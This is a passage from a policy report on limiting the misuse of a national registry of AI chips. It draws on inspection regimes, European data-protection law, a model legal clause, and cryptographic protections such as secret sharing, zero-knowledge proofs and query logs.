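The convention is weaker on punishment. The OPCW is not liable for its employees' breaches, and a national court can try an inspector only if the Director-General waives the inspector's immunity. The United States therefore added its own protections in 1998. Companies can seek compensation from the American government if they lose a trade secret because of an inspection, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. The ban on exporting samples protects companies but weakens the treaty, because other states have to trust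 laboratories in the United States.

Chemical companies' secrets appear to have stayed fairly safe, although a company might never learn of a theft. The best-known breach involved the investigation of a chemical attack at Douma in Syria, rather than company secrets. An OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules over that investigation. Outsiders are a threat too. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a nearby car park.

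The IAEA's standard agreement also limits inspectors to the minimum information they need, and a state can insist that they study its most sensitive designs on its own premises. But the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran routinely reach news organizations within hours, usually after the IAEA has sent them to member governments. Iran has also accused the IAEA of leaking the names of scientists who were later assassinated, but has not published conclusive proof.

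The clearest abuse involved a third body, the United Nations commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s. In 1999 newspapers reported, with partial confirmation from American officials, that American intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping. Governments had lent the commission many of its inspectors. Its successor employed its inspectors directly, and an AI treaty should require its inspection body to do the same.

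### Purpose limitation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a general rule against function creep, known as the purpose limitation principle. An organisation must state a specific purpose when it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation considers how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and what safeguards exist. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

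A legislature can still approve an incompatible use if it is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as security, crime prevention or taxation. The European Union did so with Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. Eurodac began operating in 2003 to show which country should handle an asylum claim, and since 2015 the police have been able to search it for suspects in serious crimes.

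Officials sometimes ignore a limit without changing the law. German law reserved contact-tracing data for public health, yet in 2021 police in Mainz obtained the details of 21 restaurant guests while investigating a death. The local health office helped them by entering a fictitious infection into the system, and prosecutors later apologised.

The GDPR would give most entries in a chip registry little protection because it covers only living people. It would cover the name and telephone number of a data centre's manager, but not the number of chips the company owns. European law treats data protection as an individual right, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that a company can rely on this right only if its official name identifies a person. Trade secret laws do protect companies, but mainly against theft and leaks, and governments can still require disclosure.

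Companies get purpose limitation only where a particular law provides it. When the European Commission investigates a cartel, for example, it may use information only for the purpose for which it acquired it. Germany's motorway toll law for lorries goes further and bars anyone from using or seizing toll records under any other law. The ban held even when police were searching for a driver who, from 2008, shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways. They could not use the toll records and caught him in 2013 with their own number-plate readers. The head of the federal police then called for access to the records, but the ban remained in place.

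### What the stronger limits had in common

The German toll law and the 1962 census amendment left officials little room for interpretation, and both covered demands from other agencies as well as voluntary disclosure. Penalties should be equally broad. The census penalty applies to the bureau's staff and others who have sworn to protect the data, but an American law on foreign-investment surveys, in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), punishes anyone who has the information and discloses it.

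It also helps if the body that keeps the records is separate from the one that wants them. American states run their own voter rolls, and the federal Justice Department has sued 31 times to obtain full copies. It had lost 26 of these cases and won none by October 2026, CBS News' *Justice Department sues California* reports. By contrast, the federal government already held both Social Security and immigration records, and two agencies linked them in 2025 without asking anyone. But Austin's removal shows that separation gives little protection if the president can replace the keeper with someone more willing to share the records.

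Oversight worked better when it came from outside the executive branch. Wartime agencies neglected to report their requests to a fellow executive official in the Budget Bureau, whereas the GAO found ATF's breach and got the records deleted. Notifying companies matters for a similar reason, because it lets them object. The oil companies' reports were passed on in secret, and nobody fixed the law. The paper company in the 1961 case knew what the government wanted and fought it in court, and Congress sided with the company within a year.

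The limits that held also had influential allies. Business groups lobbied for the 1962 amendment, and gun owners have spent decades defending the limits that protect them. Japanese Americans had little such influence in 1942. Chip companies have that kind of influence, but their small customers do not.

### A model clause for a chip registry

The following clause is for a national registry whose purpose is to catch smuggled chips:

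1. **Purposes.** Officials may use the registry only to find AI chips that someone has exported or transferred illegally, and to publish national totals.
2. **Ban on other uses.** No one may use, disclose, demand or seize an entry for any other purpose, whatever any other law allows. Courts may not admit an entry obtained in breach of this rule. Anyone who breaks it knowingly faces up to five years in prison.
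3. **Keeper.** An independent registrar keeps the entries and serves one seven-year term. Only a court may remove the registrar, for misconduct. Police and intelligence agencies may request particular entries in writing but may not have a copy of the registry.
4. **Audit.** The legislature's auditor checks every request each year and publishes the number made by each agency, with any breaches.
5. **Notice.** The registrar tells a company within 30 days that an agency has read its entry. A judge may delay this by up to six months to protect an investigation.
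6. **Expiry.** The registry closes after five years unless the legislature renews it. Any emergency exception ends after 90 days.
7. **Destruction.** When the registry closes, the registrar destroys all entries within 60 days, and every agency destroys its copies. A court may keep only the entries it needs for a case already under way.

| Part | Risk it answers | What a later legislature could still do |
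|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Broad wording that covers almost any use, as in Britain's identity law | Add a purpose |
| Ban on other uses | Another law opening the entries, as at the Bureau of Mines | Override the ban expressly, as Congress did in 1942 |
| Keeper | A government replacing a director who refuses | Move the registry into a ministry |
| Audit | Agencies failing to report their own requests | Cut the auditor's budget |
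| Notice | Secret disclosures that nobody can challenge | Allow longer delays |
| Expiry | Temporary powers becoming permanent | Renew the registry without a proper debate |
| Destruction | A new government reusing old data | Cancel the order before officials carry it out |

Each country would need to adapt the third part to its constitution. In the United States, for example, a president might argue that only the White House can decide whether to dismiss the registrar.

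In most countries an ordinary majority could repeal the whole clause, though a constitutional rule or a treaty would be harder to change. The clause would probably not have stopped Congress in March 1942, four months after Pearl Harbor, but it would have made the vote more conspicuous and the exception much shorter. No later legislature could recover entries that officials had already destroyed, so there is good reason to delete the records of scrapped chips every year rather than only when the registry closes.

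## Can the registry be designed so that other uses are impossible?

Officials cannot misuse information that a registry never received, whatever a later legislature decides. Engineers can store the information it does receive so that no single official can read it alone, or so that every reading leaves a trace. These designs rule out some uses and only make others harder, and most depend on a few people who look after secret keys.

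### Collecting less

Police in Mainz could misuse contact-tracing data because Germany's Luca app recorded which restaurants and events people had visited. 9to5Mac's *contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) points out that the police could not have abused Apple and Google's tracing system in this way, because it does not track locations.

A chip registry could record a chip's country instead of its address. That would be enough to show that a chip registered in Malaysia had turned up in China. An inspector would still need the address, but the owner could supply it when an inspection was due.

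Recording a range instead of an exact count would lose more. An entry of "50,000 to 150,000" chips for Megaspeed would have hidden the gap of about 50,000 between the company's imports and the equipment Nvidia catalogued. Ranges would be enough to identify companies that could train a frontier model, but they would conceal a lot of smuggling.

The owner could also keep all the data and send in only a cryptographic commitment to it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a full declaration, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would start by handing over a single hash that committed it to the full list, then reveal one site at a time as talks progressed.

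The scheme divides the map into 151,200 points roughly a mile apart and gives each point a place in a Merkle tree, whether or not it has a site. If the Americans suspected a hidden site, they would name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show what it had declared there. An empty entry would lead to a special inspection.

States could declare their data centres in the same way, which would reduce the risk that a location record helps saboteurs. The scheme is still a proposal. The other side would have to wait longer to check whether a declaration was accurate, and a state could refuse to reveal an awkward entry, so a treaty would have to treat refusal as a violation.

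### Why a hashed serial number hides nothing

Storing a hash of each serial number instead of the number itself might not protect a registry's entries. A thief who copied the file could hash every possible serial number and look for matches. If the thief knew that manufacturers had issued about 20 million numbers in a regular pattern, this would take 20 seconds at a million hashes a second. Even if the serial numbers were 13 random digits, a graphics card that calculates 20 billion hashes a second could try all 10 trillion possibilities in about eight minutes.

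Staff at the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, warned companies about this mistake in 2024, noting that a computer can now reverse the hash of a Social Security number in seconds. They also described how a company called Nomi tracked shoppers by hashing an identifier from their phones. Each phone produced the same hash on every visit, so Nomi could follow it without reversing the hash. Hashed serial numbers would let officials link a chip's customs, sales and data-centre records in the same way.

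The remedy, as in any commitment, is to add a secret random value, r, before hashing:

stored value = H(r ‖ serial number)

If r is 256 bits long, the thief has to try about 10^77 values of r for each serial number, which is impossible. A new r for every entry also gives the same chip a different stored value each time, so nobody can link the records.

But if the owner keeps r, an official who finds a chip in Shenzhen cannot look it up, and if the registry keeps r beside the entry, its own staff can undo the protection. One compromise is to use a single secret key for all entries, so that a serial number always gives the same label but only someone with the key can calculate it. Anyone with the key could still calculate the labels for all 20 million serial numbers, so no single person or agency should have it.

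### Decryption that needs several key holders

A method called secret sharing can divide a key among the regulator, a court and an outside body, such as the legislature's auditor, so that any two of them can use it. Suppose the key is 1,234. The computer that creates it also picks a random number, say 500, and gives holder number i the share

s_i = 1,234 + 500 × i

The regulator gets 1,734, the court 2,234 and the auditor 2,734. Any two holders can work out that the step is 500 and count back to the key, 1,234. One holder alone learns nothing, because the step could be anything. (Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock.) The holders can also each apply their share to an encrypted entry separately and then combine the results, so nobody ever has the whole key.

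Requiring every key holder to take part is risky. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election whose result could be read only if all three trustees used their keys. One trustee lost a key, so the association had to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, a system that needs all three keys has about a 3 per cent chance of failing, and one that needs any two has about a 0.03 per cent chance. But if any two keys are enough, the regulator and the auditor could read entries without the court. A registry could instead require the court's key and either of the others, and give a second court a backup of the first court's key.

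Luca already had a rule of this kind. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), nobody could decrypt a guest's details unless both the health office and the venue agreed. The rule did not stop the police in Mainz, because the health office cooperated with them (Murphy, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022).

The app's design had other weaknesses. According to the rights group Liberties, German data protection authorities objected that all health offices had the same decryption keys. Ben Stock, a researcher at the German security centre CISPA, criticised the app for fetching keys from Luca's own server without an independent body to certify them. The server also stored a record of every visit, and *Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* (2021) found that the server could link other data to a user's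 permanent pseudonym even though the contact details were encrypted. A chip registry could have the same problem if it encrypted owners' names but left the date and size of each purchase readable.

### Proving a total without revealing its parts

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a treaty limits a company to 10,000 chips and it has 4,000, 3,000 and 2,500 at three sites. For each site, the company publishes a commitment of the form

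C = g^x × u^r

where x is the number of chips, r is a secret random number, and g and u are fixed public numbers. The arithmetic again wraps around, so nobody can work back from C to x. Multiplying the three commitments adds the exponents:

C_1 × C_2 × C_3 = g^(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) × u^(r_1 + r_2 + r_3)

The result is a commitment to the total, 9,500, which an inspector can calculate without learning any of the counts. The company then has to prove that the remaining allowance, 500, is not negative. It can write 500 as a fixed number of binary digits, commit to each digit, and prove that each one is 0 or 1 without showing which. It must also prove in the same way that the count at each site is not negative, since otherwise it could enter minus 5,000 chips at one site to hide 5,000 at another.

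The cryptocurrency Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs for real payments. For arms control, the closest working model is the prototype in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). Each time a warhead moved or underwent maintenance, its owner would send the other side a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change followed the treaty's rules. The rules might require a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delayed the train beyond that, the owner could not produce the usual proof and would have to flag and explain an exception.

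Every so often, each side could pick some of the other's past commitments and ask to see particular fields, such as the location. The owner would reveal only those fields. The other side could not even count the warheads from the commitments, because it could not tell which commitments belong to the same warhead until the owner revealed the link.

Preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking one took about 23 milliseconds. If a chip registry handled a million transfers a year and each needed a similar proof, it would need about 70 such servers running all year, which would cost little compared with the chips. Perry and Zhukov expect a hash method better suited to these proofs to make them much faster.

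The prototype uses slower methods for political reasons. The United States and Russia distrust each other's hash standards, so it calculates one hash by each standard and joins the two results. This prevents undetected changes as long as either standard is sound. It protects secrecy less well, because a flaw that exposed the input of either hash would expose the record. Philippe and colleagues suggest more elaborate combinations that would keep records secret and changes detectable even if one of the hash methods failed.

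Similar proofs could cover what chips do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the second processor in a chip's protective enclosure also sign statements about the chip's work. A developer could combine these statements to prove that a training run stayed below a limit on operations without revealing the exact number. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The sealed enclosure is the harder part, because it would have to erase its keys if anyone tried to open it.

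### Comparing two lists without disclosing them

Suppose a dealer is offered 800 second-hand chips and wants to know whether any are stolen. The police have a list of 5,000 stolen chips but do not want to publish it, and the dealer does not want to reveal its stock. They can use private set intersection, a way to find the items that two lists share without disclosing the others. If H now turns a serial number into a suitable large number, the check works as follows:

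1. The police choose a secret number a, calculate H(x)^a for each stolen chip x, shuffle the results and send them to the dealer.
2. The dealer chooses a secret number b, calculates H(y)^b for each chip y on offer and sends the results to the police.
3. The police raise each of the dealer's values to the power a and return them in the same order.
4. The dealer raises each of the police's values to the power b and looks for matches.

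The method works because H(x)^(ab) is the same whichever power is applied first. If three values match, the dealer knows which three of its chips are stolen. The police learn only that the dealer checked 800 chips. Neither side can uncover the other's list by guessing serial numbers, as the thief could with plain hashes, because neither knows the other's secret number.

A dishonest dealer could submit all 20 million possible numbers and learn the entire police list. The police should therefore limit the size of each check and require a fresh signature from every chip to show that the dealer has it. A thief with a stolen shipment could still check which of its chips the police already knew about.

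Google has used a related technique since 2019 to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords. Its use by investigators is less advanced. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes protocols for finding unknown suspects, but they are research designs.

### A record of every query

Estonia's Data Tracker, available on the state website since 2017, shows people which state agencies have looked at their data, when and why. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said it had helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

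Joining the tracker is voluntary for most agencies, and uptake has been slow. *Riik surub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks* (Volkova, 2025) reported that 15 databases had joined, and a year later there were 22. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to make the tracker compulsory for about 300 databases, including those of the police and the security service. *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi*, from the public broadcaster ERR, reported that Pakosta hoped parliament would pass the bill before the next election. People under surveillance would find out only after the case had ended.

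The bill's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), allows exceptions but requires agencies to justify them. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), the finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT) argued that the tracker should cover lookups by an agency's own officials as well as queries between agencies. Covering internal lookups matters because an official who misuses a registry may well work for the agency that keeps it.

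A registry can be misused when people cannot see the queries, as happened with bank records in Estonia. Between January 2024 and February 2025, agencies sent banks tens of thousands of requests through a state register meant for enforcing debts. The Chancellor of Justice, an independent legal watchdog, found that agencies had obtained bank data without a proper legal basis, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. When the register opened, every agency with access to the system it replaced automatically received access.

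In the summer of 2025, the minister cut off access to bank data for the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering. The unit had still not regained access when parliament approved new rules in October 2026 (Daily Baltic, *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access*, 2026). The finance minister called the long interruption disproportionate. A clear legal basis from the start would have protected both account holders and money-laundering investigations.

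A chip registry could record a commitment to every query in an append-only log with outside witnesses, and show the query to the company later, since immediate notice would warn smugglers. The log is much more useful if officials cannot get an answer without logging the query. The court's computer could enforce this by applying its key share only after confirming that the query is in the log.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | Use so far |
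|---|---|---|---|
| Less detailed data | Addresses or exact counts, from everyone but the owner | Officials miss smaller discrepancies | Common in official statistics |
| Data left with the owner | Everything not yet revealed, from the registry and other states | The owner can refuse to reveal it | Proposed for nuclear sites |
| Shared decryption | Encrypted entries, from any one key holder | Lost keys and slower answers | Cryptographers' elections; a related rule in Luca |
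| Zero-knowledge proofs | The parts of a total, from inspectors | Computing time and specialist software | Zcash; a prototype for warheads |
| Private set intersection | Items that are not on both lists, from the other party | Someone must control what goes on the lists | Password checks |
| Query log | Nothing; it exposes officials' searches | Connecting every database | 22 Estonian databases |

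### Deleting data from a permanent log

A law may require the registry to delete a scrapped chip's record, but removing an entry from an append-only log makes the log fail its checks. The registry can instead keep each record in an ordinary database with its own random value r, and log only the hash H(r ‖ record). To delete the record, it erases both the record and r. The hash stays in the log, so later proofs still work, but nobody can use it to test a guess about the record without r.

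If the database has been copied onto backup tapes, the registry can encrypt each record with its own key and destroy that key rather than erase every copy of the record. This works only if nobody has copied the key and the encryption remains secure.

A registry with a duty to delete records should also create each r independently. Perry and Zhukov's prototype instead calculates all its random values from one master key, which saves storage. But anyone who has that key can recreate the r for a deleted record and start guessing serial numbers.

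Deleting a record still leaves some traces. The log shows when the registry added the entry, and a thousand entries on one afternoon might point to a delivery that journalists had reported. Publishing entries in daily batches of a fixed size, padded with dummy entries, would hide this. The company's signature should be stored in the record that gets deleted, because in the log it would reveal who filed the entry. Erasing the registry's copy also does not remove copies in court files or at other agencies.

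Whether the remaining hash is personal data under European law depends on who could identify the person. National Law Review describes an EU ruling that comments from shareholders and creditors, whose names had been replaced with codes, could count as anonymous for a recipient with no means of identifying who wrote them. By that reasoning, a hash whose r no longer exists should be safe to keep, but a plain hash of a manager's telephone number would not be.

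### One query from suspicion to answer

Suppose a registry had existed when the security firm Lava found the identifiers of 32 Nvidia chips that appeared to be in China, and that each entry had a label calculated from the chip's identifier with a shared secret key. The owner, country and date of the last transfer would be encrypted separately. Reading any of them would require the court's key share and one other. An investigation might then go like this:

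1. An export-control investigator requests the last registered owner of each chip and attaches Lava's evidence.
2. The registrar checks that the request fits the registry's legal purpose and adds a commitment to it to the log.
3. A judge approves a search for those 32 identifiers and allows the investigator to see only the owner and the transfer date.
4. The registrar's and the court's computers confirm that the request is in the log, then use their key shares to calculate 32 labels. The database contains 31 of them.
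5. The two computers decrypt the approved fields. They show that 28 chips went to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur in March and three to a reseller in Singapore.
6. An inspector asks both companies to produce the chips and has each chip sign a fresh random number. The reseller produces all three, but the cloud company cannot produce any of its 28.
7. Thirty days after the search, both companies receive notice of it, unless the judge has allowed a delay. They can check the notice against the log.

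The investigator now has a strong lead on 28 chips. Someone may have copied the reseller's three identifiers onto other hardware, and the chip without an entry may never have been registered. The investigator has not learned how many other chips either company owns, or who rents them. The judge might need a day, but the calculations would take only seconds.

### Collusion, complexity and orders to hand over keys

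Investigators often do not know which chip they want. They may be looking for every company that buys more chips than its electricity supply could run, or for a group of buyers with the same director. The system above could not run either search. A legislature could approve some calculations in advance, such as comparing every large owner's purchases with its installed chips and reporting only the gaps. But someone would have to design a separate protocol for each kind of search, and smugglers would change their methods. For a registry meant to catch smugglers, these limits are a good reason to let a small team search some fields in readable form, with every search logged. A treaty registry needs fewer kinds of search, so it could keep more of its data hidden.

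Complicated protections can also contain mistakes that few people can spot. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examines a system that used commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and a public log to hold an authority to its own rules. Its designer had checked informally that the system would expose a dishonest authority, but researchers later discovered that anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse an honest one. In a chip registry, a flaw like that could let a smuggler discredit a genuine search. The simpler protections, such as collecting less data and logging queries, should therefore come first.

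Shared keys offer no protection if enough of the holders cooperate. They could copy the database and decrypt it on another computer, and the log would not show it. Hardware that never releases a key share makes this harder, but it is more important that the holders answer to different people, since a regulator, a prosecutor and a ministry's auditor might all take orders from the same government.

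That government could also pass a law ordering the holders to surrender their shares. American constitutional law would probably not protect them. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) analyses how far the right against self-incrimination limits such orders, but companies do not have that right, and officials who hold a key share would rarely incriminate themselves by surrendering it. A key holder in another country could refuse, though few governments would give a foreign body a veto over their own police. Even if the registrar had already destroyed the records, a legislature could order companies to file the same information again.
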